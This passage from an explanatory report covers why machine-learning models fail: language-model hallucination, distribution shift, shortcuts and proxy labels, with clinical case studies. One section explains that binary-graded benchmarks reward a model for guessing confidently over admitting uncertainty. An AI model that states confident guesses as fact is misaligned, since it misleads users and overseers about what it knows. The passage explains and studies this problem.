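Σ p × (1 − p)^(N − 1)

which is exactly the expected probability of meeting an unrecorded diagnosis after N − 1 patients.

By the 3/n bound, any one diagnosis missing from the 300 records probably affects no more than 1% of patients. But many diagnoses may be missing, and together they can account for a tenth of patients. The estimate gives their combined share without identifying any of them.

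### Why language models state false facts

A language model assigns probabilities to text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers fit the model to a very large collection of documents so that it produces text with roughly the frequencies found in them. Further training turns the resulting base model into an assistant. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model produces. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

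Birthdays are useful for studying the problem because they follow no pattern. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help someone work out the next person's. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The number that appear once matters because, by the Good–Turing estimate, it indicates how many other birthdays the data lack. The model may still get the birthdays that appear once right, since it has seen them.

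Kalai and colleagues explain why the model would state a wrong date for those people instead of saying nothing. They compare producing statements with judging whether a given statement is valid, and show that a model that can't judge validity well must make errors when it produces statements.

Let V be the set of valid statements, E the set of plausible false ones, and |V| and |E| their sizes. Imagine a quiz in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are picked at random from E. We can use the language model as the judge by calling a statement valid if the model would produce it with a probability above 1/|E|. Write err_quiz for the share of items it misjudges, and err for the probability that it produces a false statement when it generates text. Then

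err ≥ 2 × err_quiz − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probability that the model assigns to the statements it classifies as valid and the share of the training text that those statements make up.

The proof handles the two kinds of mistake in the quiz separately. Suppose the model wrongly accepts a share a of the false statements. It produces each of them with a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least a share a of its output. Suppose it also wrongly rejects valid statements that make up a share b of the training text. The total probability that the model gives to all the statements it rejects is then at least b − δ. Each valid statement among them has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, and false statements account for the rest. Adding the two parts gives the result, since err_quiz is (a + b)/2.

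If one person's birthday is missing from the data, a model might give each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are false. Because 1/365 is just under the threshold of 1/364, the model rejects every date. It misjudges the valid half of the quiz, so err_quiz is 1/2, and δ is zero. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's true error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

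### When the argument doesn't apply

The argument holds only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues treat δ as a measure of miscalibration, and argue that pretraining keeps it small because a base model learns to match the frequencies in its training text. Further training can increase δ.

A model that answers "I don't know" to every question never gives a false birthday. The inequality still holds, but δ is about 1 because the model puts all its probability on a sentence that is rare in the training text. The lower bound is then zero or negative, so it doesn't imply any errors. A model can therefore avoid these errors by abstaining, but only if its output differs from the text it was trained to imitate.

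Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis covers models that search for information, and the inequality applies to them too. But a model that finds the right date in a public register can tell it apart from the other 364, so its err_quiz is low, and so is the bound. If the search finds nothing, it lowers neither err_quiz nor the bound.

The 20% figure also doesn't apply where facts follow a pattern. For example, someone who knows how to add can add two large numbers correctly without having seen their sum before. Models can still make errors in such cases for other reasons. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the correct answer is 1 and counting letters doesn't require rare knowledge. The argument also doesn't account for false statements that the training text may contain, which would probably raise the error rate.

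### Must errors occur, and how often?

The 20% example goes back to a theorem about calibrated models that Kalai and Vempala proved in 2024. The theorem left open whether a model could avoid hallucinating through some form of miscalibration other than abstaining. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that the deciding property is innovation rather than calibration. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data. In their setting, a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, and only models that innovate can hallucinate.

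The second half follows from their assumption that everything in the training data is true. The first half depends on two further assumptions, that true statements are a tiny fraction of all possible ones and that the training data give no clue about which unseen statements are true. Suppose one unseen statement in a million is true, and the model gives unseen statements 5% of its probability. However the model divides up that 5%, on average all but a millionth of it goes to false statements.

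A model counts as hallucinating if it gives any false statement a positive probability, even one in a billion, so whether it hallucinates at all is a weak test. How often it hallucinates depends on how much it innovates, meaning how much probability it gives to statements that weren't in its training data. If that probability is 0.1%, the model can't hallucinate more than 0.1% of the time. A model that only repeats sentences from its training data never hallucinates, but it isn't much use for anything except quotation.

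Das and Srivastava also conclude that more data alone can't eliminate hallucination as long as the model innovates. One version of the 2024 bound gets weaker as the training data grow, and for a large enough dataset it no longer implies any hallucination. Das and Srivastava remove this dependence on the amount of data without adding assumptions. More data may still make hallucination rarer by leaving fewer facts unseen.

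The weak assumption is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for much of science, where existing knowledge makes some new hypotheses far more plausible than others. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, replace it with a middle group of unseen statements that the data make plausible but don't settle. If half the statements in that group are true, a model that draws on it would make, on average, one discovery for each false statement, while a model that never went beyond its data would make no discoveries. They also trained models to propose materials and DNA changes, and found that training sets with more facts that appear only once led to more discoveries.

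### Tests that reward guessing

Developers could train a model to say "I don't know" instead of making a false statement, but Kalai and colleagues think the way the field grades models discourages this. Most of the main tests, like many school exams, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

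Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 of 100 questions. For the other 30, the first answers "I don't know", and the second guesses and gets three right. The second model scores 73 and the first 70, although the second also gives 27 false answers. A developer who chooses between versions of a model by such scores will keep choosing the one that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues don't think that adding a few tests for hallucination will fix the problem, because developers would still compete on the many tests that penalize models for abstaining. They want the main tests to be scored differently. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which competes on these tests. Their argument establishes that the current scoring favors guessing over abstaining, but not how much of the hallucination in finished assistants results from it.

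A different scoring rule could give one point for a right answer and zero for "I don't know", and take away c points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability q then gains q − c(1 − q) on average by answering, which is positive only if q is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of one point, it should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with three points, when it is more than 75% sure. In the example, a one-point penalty leaves the cautious model's score at 70 and lowers the guessing model's to 46.

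A penalty for wrong answers removes the reward for guessing, but the model's confidence must also be accurate. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and only 40% of the answers the model gives with 80% confidence are right. The model will keep answering those questions and lose an average of 1.4 points on each.

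## Why does a model that passes its tests fail in a new place or time?

A model can get 95% of its test cases right and do much worse at another hospital, even if nobody made a mistake in the testing. The test score usually measures only how well the model does on data from the same source as its training data. Finding out how it does elsewhere requires external validation, which is testing the finished model on data from a place or time not used to build it.

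### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the probability distribution of the training data and that of the deployment population. The difference can be in how often each description x occurs, written p(x); how often each outcome y occurs, p(y); or the probability of outcome y among cases with description x, p(y|x).

- A change in p(x) means different kinds of case, for example when a hospital takes in older patients or buys a new scanner. If p(y|x) stays the same and the training data include some of these cases, reweighting can correct the mix.
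- A change in p(y) means that the outcome becomes more or less common, as when an epidemic ends.
- A change in p(y|x) means that the same description now goes with a different outcome. After a new drug arrives, more patients with the same test results survive, so a model trained on older records overestimates deaths.

These changes can occur together. If a disease becomes rarer but sick patients have the same symptoms as before, p(y) falls, and so does the probability that a patient with a given symptom has the disease.

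Suppose a model flags 90% of sick patients (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of healthy ones (its specificity). A hospital tests it on 1,000 patients in winter, when 20% have the disease, and keeps using it in summer, when 2% do.

| Out of 1,000 patients | Winter | Summer |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 200 | 20 |
| Sick patients flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Share of flagged patients who are sick | 69% | 15.5% |

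The model's accuracy is 90% in both seasons, so someone who monitored only accuracy would not notice the change. But a doctor who still took a positive result to mean a 69% chance of disease would overestimate that chance by more than 50 percentage points.

If the hospital knows how common the disease is now, it can correct the figure without retraining the model. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), here 0.9/0.1 = 9. In winter the odds rise from 1:4 to 9:4, a probability of 69%. In summer they rise from 1:49 to 9:49, or 15.5%. The correction assumes that sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. If the summer cases are mostly mild, the model may miss more of them.

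### A bound on the error in a new setting

Shai Ben-David and colleagues worked out a limit on how badly a model can do in a new setting. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, give a version of it for a single model:

error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + distance + λ

The last two terms both depend on the single classifier that has the smallest total error over the two settings. λ is that total, the classifier's error in the old setting plus its error in the new one. The distance is how often the model disagrees with this classifier in the new setting, minus how often it does so in the old one.

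The proof takes three steps. First, if the model gets a new case wrong, either it disagrees with the best classifier or the best classifier is wrong too, so the model's error in the new setting is at most their rate of disagreement there plus the best classifier's error there. Second, by definition, their disagreement in the new setting equals their disagreement in the old setting plus the distance. Third, whenever they disagree on an old case, at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement in the old setting is at most the sum of their errors there. Combining these steps gives the bound. With an old error of 5%, a distance of 10 points and a λ of 4%, the model's error in the new setting is at most 19%.

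Nobody can work out λ in advance, because that takes correct answers from the new setting. Mishra and Liu set it to zero by assuming that one rule gives the correct answers in both places. But suppose that one hospital puts a marker on the X-rays of its sick patients and another puts the same marker on those of its healthy patients. Half the X-rays at each hospital carry the marker, and the model can use only the marker. The two sets of descriptions are identical, so the distance is zero and a comparison of the unlabelled X-rays would show no difference. But λ is 100%, because any rule that is right about an X-ray at the first hospital is wrong about it at the second. A model with no errors at the first hospital would therefore get every patient at the second wrong.

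A large λ also limits attempts to adapt a model to a new setting. *Domain adaptation in small-scale and heterogeneous biological datasets* describes an attempt to transfer what a network had learned from product photographs to real-world pictures of objects. The network's accuracy on the real-world pictures fell by 10% because the lighting, angles and backgrounds were too different.

### Shortcuts

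A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no stable connection to that answer. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are sick, a marker on the X-ray matches the diagnosis in 95% of cases, and a visible sign in the lung matches it in 85%. If their errors are independent, the marker is more likely to be right whenever the two conflict. The rule with the lowest error therefore follows the marker, and it scores 95% on a test set from the same hospital. At a hospital where the marker is unrelated to the diagnosis, this rule is right half the time, while a rule based on the lung sign would still be right 85% of the time.

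More X-rays from the first hospital would not help, because the marker is the better predictor there. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) proves more generally that a model can fail on another population even if it has the lowest possible error over the whole training population and performs nearly perfectly on it.

A feature can also cause trouble without predicting anything in the training data. In *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021), a network trained on pictures of people who all had black hair gave less confident predictions when everyone in the test pictures had grey hair. The researchers also trained a network on pictures in which hair colour went with gender. When they reversed the pairing in the test pictures, the network's answers reversed too.

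Now suppose the marker and the lung sign each match the diagnosis in 90% of the first hospital's X-rays. One model relies on the marker and another on the lung sign, and both score 90% on the test. At the second hospital, the model that relies on the marker scores 50%, while the other still scores 90%. The training data and the test score don't determine which of the two models a developer gets, a problem D'Amour and others call underspecification. The result may depend on the design of the network or on the random numbers its training starts from.

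*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) gives a close example. Two common types of image network, DenseNet and ResNet, swapped places in the ranking between CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, and MIMIC-CXR, a collection from Boston. Heat maps of the image areas that most influenced each network's output suggest a reason. DenseNet relied mainly on the upper right of the lungs, which fits where collapsed lungs caused by medical treatment tend to appear in CheXpert, while ResNet used a wider area. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because a heat map shows where a network found its evidence but not what the evidence was.

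### What external tests have found

Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, built a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen stay with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1.

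Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms. Epic disputed the study. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined the onset of sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Part of the gap between Epic's results and the study's may therefore come from the different definitions rather than from different patients. A difference in how common sepsis was can't explain the gap alone, because the AUC compares patients who have sepsis with patients who don't, so it stays the same if sepsis merely becomes rarer.

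*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) made a more systematic comparison. It took models trained on each of four public X-ray collections and tested them on the other three. On X-rays from their own collection, the best models had AUCs between 0.85 and 0.94. Models trained on PadChest, from Spain, scored highest, but their AUC fell by 0.2 to 0.3 on CheXpert or MIMIC-CXR. A second measure, which reflects how many of the flagged patients are really sick, fell by more than 0.5. That drop is harder to interpret because the measure also falls when a condition is rarer, as in the summer hospital, even if the model is no worse at recognising it.

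The problem also occurs outside medicine. *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (O'Shea-Wheller and Murray, 2026) cites a network that identifies animals in photographs from automatic cameras, trained on over three million images from 18 studies across the United States. It was about 97% accurate on images from those studies, but its accuracy on other datasets from the same region was as low as about 36%. The paper also cites work on bird flocks in which the models with the best scores on standard computer-vision measures weren't the most accurate when people checked the results by hand.

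O'Shea-Wheller and Murray conclude that most, if not all, current measures of how well models transfer are severely misleading outside tightly constrained tasks. They argue from a handful of examples and no new experiment, and the 36% is a worst result, so their article doesn't establish how often models fail this badly.

### Is the best model in the old setting also the best in the new one?

Even if every model gets worse in a new place, their ranking may hold. Earlier research found that, across many models, those with higher accuracy in the old setting tend to have higher accuracy in the new one, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. Some researchers took this as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare, since a model that gained accuracy from a shortcut should do worse where the shortcut fails.

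Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, tested whether the pattern holds within parts of the new data. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each task and recorded which new cases each model got right. They used an algorithm to search for a large group of new cases on which the models with higher accuracy in the old setting had lower accuracy. They counted a group if the correlation between the two accuracies was −0.3 or below.

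| Task | New setting | Largest group found |
|---|---|---|
| Any finding in a chest X-ray | MIMIC-CXR | 55,000 of 71,433 |
| Toxic comments | Comments involving other demographic groups | 25,000 of 52,823 |
| Tumours in tissue samples | Another hospital | 60,000 of 146,722 |
| Objects in photographs | Another photo collection | 800 of 2,656 |
| Animals in camera images | Another camera | 1,500 of 6,122 |
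| Objects in pictures | Sketches | 250 of 3,929 |

For X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the new patients but −0.60 in the group of 55,000. A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Model A is more accurate than model B in the old setting. Among 1,000 new patients, A is correct for 600 of the first 750 and B for 615. For the other 250, A is correct for 225 and B for 150. A is more accurate overall, with 825 correct answers to B's 765, although it is slightly less accurate for three quarters of the patients.

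In Jarvis (2026), *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. Those percentages are the sizes of the groups in the table. A negative correlation across thousands of models means that models with higher accuracy in the old setting tend to do worse on a group, but the best model need not be the worst there. When the correlation is −0.3, accuracy in the old setting accounts for only 9% of the variation between models in accuracy on the group.

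To check that the algorithm hadn't found a negative correlation only because it was set up to find one, Salaudeen and colleagues measured the correlation on models not used in the search. It stayed negative even when the two sets of models had different designs, though it was weaker. Randomly chosen groups kept the positive correlation. The cases that most models got wrong showed almost no correlation, so the groups the algorithm found weren't simply collections of hard cases. In the camera images, the selected group contained partly hidden animals and infrared pictures, while the images left out looked more like the training data, with animals in the centre of the frame by day.

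The X-ray group is harder to describe. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the lining of the lungs or an enlarged central chest cavity. But one category of lung-lining condition was only slightly more common in the group (68%) than among all the new patients (61%). The algorithm also needs the right answers to find a group, so a hospital can't use it to decide in advance which patients need a different model.

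These results undermine the inference that shortcuts are rare, but they don't overturn accuracy on the line as a claim about averages. A buyer who cares only about the average can still start with the model that did best in the old setting. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in their preprint that the positive correlation "is often" a result of combining different kinds of case, but softened this to "can be" in the published abstract.

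### When the shortcut is real biology

Some correlations hold in most places but still mislead for particular patients. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026) examines models that predict a tumour's genetic features from microscope images, a method that would be cheaper than laboratory testing. The study analysed more than 8,000 samples of breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancer.

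One target was mutations in the BRAF gene. These often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign that the tumour's cells repair their DNA badly. A model can predict BRAF mutations by recognising signs of MSI, and it will be right as long as the two occur together. When the researchers looked only at tumours with MSI, or only at high-grade breast cancers, accuracy fell substantially.

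Technology Networks' *AI Cancer Tools Risk "Shortcut Learning"* reports that the image models scored just over 80% on certain predictions, compared with about 75% for tumour grade alone. Pathologists already assess grade, so on these predictions the models add only about five points to what pathologists could work out without them.

The fall within subgroups needs careful interpretation, because any model that uses the grade will do worse among tumours of the same grade, even if using it is reasonable. Since the link between BRAF and MSI is partly biological, it may be the same at the next hospital, in which case the model's average accuracy would hold up there. The model would still give wrong predictions for patients who have one without the other, for whom a separate BRAF test is most informative.

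### Does more varied training data help?

Varied training data can make a shortcut less useful. Suppose a developer combines equal numbers of X-rays from ten hospitals, and the marker matches the diagnosis in 95% of cases at one hospital and in half the cases at the other nine. Overall, the marker matches in 54.5% of cases, so training now favours the lung sign, which matches in 85%.

But a flexible network may be able to recognise the first hospital's X-rays and use the marker only for those. Combining data from different hospitals can even create a shortcut. If 30% of patients at one hospital and 1% at another have pneumonia, anything in the image that identifies the hospital will help predict pneumonia.

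The evidence is similarly mixed. The weather model trained without strong cyclones from one ocean clearly benefited from training on those from other oceans, probably because the physics of these storms is the same everywhere. The X-ray models in Salaudeen and colleagues' experiment were trained on data from four collections, but the negative correlation still appeared. The camera network was trained on three million images from 18 studies and still did badly on some new datasets.

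Salaudeen and colleagues also tested models trained on very large collections of images and text, without training them further on the task. Models with higher accuracy in the old setting generally had higher accuracy on the selected groups, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers warn against taking this as evidence of robustness, because the models may have been trained on these public datasets. If they weren't, the "old" setting was as new to them as the new one.

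### Searching the data for likely shortcuts

A developer can look for shortcuts before training a model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called G-AUDIT, which scores each recorded attribute for utility and detectability. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the right answer, and detectability measures how well an algorithm can infer the attribute from the image, text or table. A model can exploit an attribute as a shortcut only if both scores are high.

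They applied it to a collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, in which the task is to tell malignant from benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and original image size have no medical meaning, but they probably indicate which clinic or camera the image came from. The original size was still detectable even though the researchers had cropped and resized all the images to the same dimensions. An audit limited to age, sex and skin colour would have missed the most likely shortcuts.

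Drenkow and colleagues estimated the possible damage by adding an artificial attribute with a known utility and measuring how much a model's AUC could fall. For an attribute as useful as the year or the image size, it could fall by up to about 0.2. This is what could happen if a model relied on the attribute, and doesn't show that any existing model does. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which presented an earlier version of the method, compared the method's warnings with the behaviour of hundreds of trained models and found that it reliably identified artefacts that people could hardly see.

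Interpreting the scores also requires medical judgement. In intensive-care records, the method flagged ventilator use as highly detectable, but patients on ventilators are sicker, so ventilator use is a valid input for a model that predicts deaths. The method can't flag an attribute that nobody recorded. A utility of zero for skin colour means only that skin colour doesn't help to predict the answer in this dataset, so the model could still be less accurate for people with dark skin.

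### Estimating accuracy without right answers

A hospital considering a model usually has plenty of its own X-rays, but experts have to spend time labeling them with the right answers. Several methods try to estimate accuracy without those labels, including one that uses the model's confidence. If the model got 900 of 1,000 old cases right, the method finds the confidence level that the model exceeded on exactly 900 of the 1,000 old cases, say 70%. If the model's confidence exceeds 70% on only 800 of 1,000 new cases, the method estimates the new accuracy at 80%.

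*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods with 1,444 models on 29 datasets. It measured how well each method ranked the models by accuracy, using a rank correlation in which 1 is a perfect order, and called a method effective if it scored above 0.7. Nine of the ten methods were effective on two sets of pictures with artificial damage such as blur. Nine were also effective on photographs with unfamiliar backgrounds, perhaps because a new background mostly changes p(x) and leaves p(y|x) alone. None were effective on two sets of animal pictures from new camera locations.

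The methods did worst where a shortcut had failed. In one dataset of faces, most people with blond hair in the training data were women, and the models confidently classified blond men as not blond. Any method that takes high confidence as a sign of accuracy will give such a model a good score. For sick women in the CheXpert X-rays, six of the ten methods' scores correlated negatively with accuracy, so they tended to rate less accurate models higher. Small groups alone weren't the cause, since the five methods Yu and colleagues tried on another dataset mostly worked when they divided it by type of object, without a shortcut.

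A method whose estimates have a correlation near 1 with the models' true accuracy can choose between models, but the estimates themselves may still be far off. Mishra and Liu instead aim for a safe upper limit on the error. They train a second classifier to agree with the model on the old cases and disagree with it as much as possible on the new ones, except where new cases resemble old ones. The resulting amount of disagreement replaces the unknown distance in the bound. Their limits were closer to the true error than those of an earlier method and still rarely too low, but they depend on the assumption that λ is zero.

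O'Shea-Wheller and Murray recommend testing a model on labelled data from the place where people will use it, and suggest that publications link to online tools that let readers try a model on their own images. Measuring average accuracy can take relatively few cases. With 400 randomly chosen patients and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about four points. Sensitivity takes many more, as in the tuberculosis studies, because it is measured only on patients who have the disease. If 2% of patients have it, the hospital would have to label about 5,000 cases to get 100 sick patients, and a sensitivity of 90% would still have a margin of error of about six points.

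## What if the data record something other than what one wants to know?

The tests described so far compare a model's answers with the recorded answers and treat the records as correct. But a hospital that wants to know who is ill may only have records of who received a diagnosis, or of how much each patient's care cost. A model trained on those records learns to predict diagnoses or costs, even if the patients in them are a representative sample.

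Let Y be the quantity someone wants to know and Z the quantity in the records. Write E[Y | x] for the average of Y among cases with description x. The error of the model's prediction f(x) then has two parts:

f(x) − E[Y | x] = (f(x) − E[Z | x]) + (E[Z | x] − E[Y | x])

The model's error has two parts. The first is its error in predicting the recorded quantity, Z. A held-out test measures this part, which shrinks as the data grow if the model is flexible enough. The second is the gap between Z and the quantity that matters, Y. This gap doesn't depend on the model or the number of records, and a test set from the same source can't reveal it because that set also contains Z and not Y.

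### Health-care costs in place of illness

A proxy label is a recorded quantity that developers train a system on in place of the one that matters. Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments, and use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one such algorithm at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their scores were in the top 3%. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who could propose them for the programme.

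The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, without the patient's race, to predict the total cost of care in the next year. It predicted cost well for both Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

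Both findings can be true because care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients were insured, so lack of insurance can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons, including transport, work and childcare, discrimination, and distrust of the health system, but their data don't show how much each contributes.

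The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of illness, because people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions. The researchers therefore compared blood pressure and laboratory results too. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real algorithm might raise the share by less, because it would have to predict patients' health for the coming year, whereas the simulation used their actual health in that year.

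They then trained three new models the same way, each to predict a different label, and tested them on a held-out third of the data. The table shows the share of each outcome found among the 3% of patients each model rated highest.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
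| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding the outcome it had trained on, so a developer who tested all three on total cost would choose the first. The models differed by less than five percentage points on any of the three outcomes, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last.

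A proxy label can be good enough for some purposes. If costs understated illness by the same amount for everyone, patients would rank in the same order by cost as by illness, and the programme would choose the same people. The harm here arose because costs understated illness more for one group than for another.

### Outcomes that depend on earlier decisions

Even a correctly recorded outcome, such as death, can mislead if it depends on how people treated the case. In the mid-1990s, a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One of its methods produced readable rules, including one that said a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

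Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other patients in the data. This was because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher.

To decide whether to admit a pneumonia patient, a doctor needs to know what would happen if the patient stayed at home. Suppose that 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die at home, but only 5% die after intensive care. If every asthma patient in the records went to intensive care, their recorded death rate is 5%, compared with 11% for all pneumonia patients. The model will predict 5% for asthma patients, and the prediction will look accurate on the test set because the asthma patients there went to intensive care too. But if a hospital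 used the prediction to send 1,000 of these patients home, 200 would die instead of 50. Reweighting the records can't correct the error, because they contain no asthma patients who stayed at home.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a single weight. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight. They knew ways to repair the networks for asthma too, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed, such as a link between pregnancy and lower risk that arose because pregnant women receive more intensive treatment.

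Caruana and colleagues later tried a method that is easier to inspect. It fits a separate curve for each feature and for a few pairs of features, then adds them up. On data from 14,199 pneumonia patients, its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843. The model again assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma, and also to those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more intensive care.

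A doctor can delete the asthma curve from this model or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. But the records don't show how large the increase should be, so that number has to come from elsewhere. The repair may also lower the model's score on the old test set, because asthma patients in that set did die less often. A developer who kept only changes that improved the score would reject the repair.

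### Random and systematic errors

Some labels are wrong. A larger dataset can average out random errors, but not systematic ones, which tend in one direction for some kind of case. If a blood pressure reading is typically off by 10 points in either direction at random, the average of 10,000 readings is typically off by 0.1. If the device always reads five points too low, the average will also be five points too low, no matter how many readings there are.

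Yes-or-no labels are a little more complicated. In the following example, 60% of the patients in each of two groups are sick.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who are sick | 60% | 60% |
| Recorded as sick if a clerk enters one label in ten wrongly, at random | 58% | 58% |
| Recorded as sick if doctors miss half the sick patients in group B | 60% | 30% |

In general, if a share p of patients are sick and a share e of labels are wrong at random, the recorded share is

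p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

which here is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%. Random errors pull every probability towards 50%, and more data doesn't remove this bias. But as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, they don't change which group has the higher probability or whether it is above 50%. With 100 records, a recorded share of 58% could fall below 50% by chance. With 10,000 records that is very unlikely, so a model that has to give a yes-or-no answer will call these patients sick, which is the best single answer. If someone knows the error rate, they can also solve the formula for p and recover the true 60%.

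The doctors' errors are worse because they affect only one group. With 10,000 records from group B, the share recorded as sick will be within about one point of 30%, and the model will classify everyone in the group as healthy. On a test set with the same errors, it will score 70% for that group, although its true accuracy there is 40%.

Diseases that take years to diagnose may cause this kind of error. Thomas (2026), in *Risks and Limitations of AI in the Life Sciences*, gives the example of lupus, which she says takes an average of six to eight years to diagnose. Many people who have lupus are therefore recorded as not having it. A model trained on those records will underestimate how common the disease is. If doctors rely on the model, they may miss more cases, and those patients will then be recorded as healthy in the next set of records.

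### Labels that are themselves predictions

Errors can also spread when people fill a database with predictions and then use it to train new models. UniProt, the most widely used database of protein functions, has more than 253 million sequences, and experts have carefully reviewed less than 0.3% of them, according to *Microenvironment awareness pragmatic analysis for generative enzyme function reasoning*. Software assigned most of the functions by copying them from similar proteins.

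Copying labels between similar proteins often fails for paralogs, which are related proteins that arose when a gene was duplicated and the two versions evolved separately. Paralogs can look very similar but do different jobs. *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* (de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which automatic methods mislabelled up to 80% of the members of a protein family.

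Another team trained a neural network called DeepECTransformer on a dataset of 22 million enzymes. Thomas (2025) reports in *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* that the network did well on a held-out test. The team then used it to predict functions for *E. coli* proteins whose functions they classed as unknown. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues checked all 453 predictions by hand against databases and published experiments.

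| Result of the check | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Correct, but the function was already in UniProt | 136 |
| Correct, but less precise than existing knowledge | 27 |
| Correct, and confirmed by publications that UniProt had missed | 3 |
| Uncertain | 42 |
| Wrong: the function belongs to a paralog | 42 |
| Wrong: other published evidence contradicts it | 77 |
| Wrong: the same EC number repeated for many proteins | 126 |

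In total, 166 predictions (37%) were correct and 245 (54%) conflicted with the evidence. A specialist could easily spot some of the errors. The model identified one protein as the enzyme that makes mycothiol, a substance that *E. coli* doesn't produce. It assigned another protein a reaction that a different enzyme was already known to carry out, even though bacteria with a mutation in that enzyme couldn't perform the reaction.

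The repeated predictions included 12 proteins labelled as histidine kinases, a common type of enzyme. None resembled the known histidine kinases, and experiments had already established other functions for eight of them. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues suggest that the model defaults to labels that are common in its training data when it finds nothing useful in a protein's sequence.

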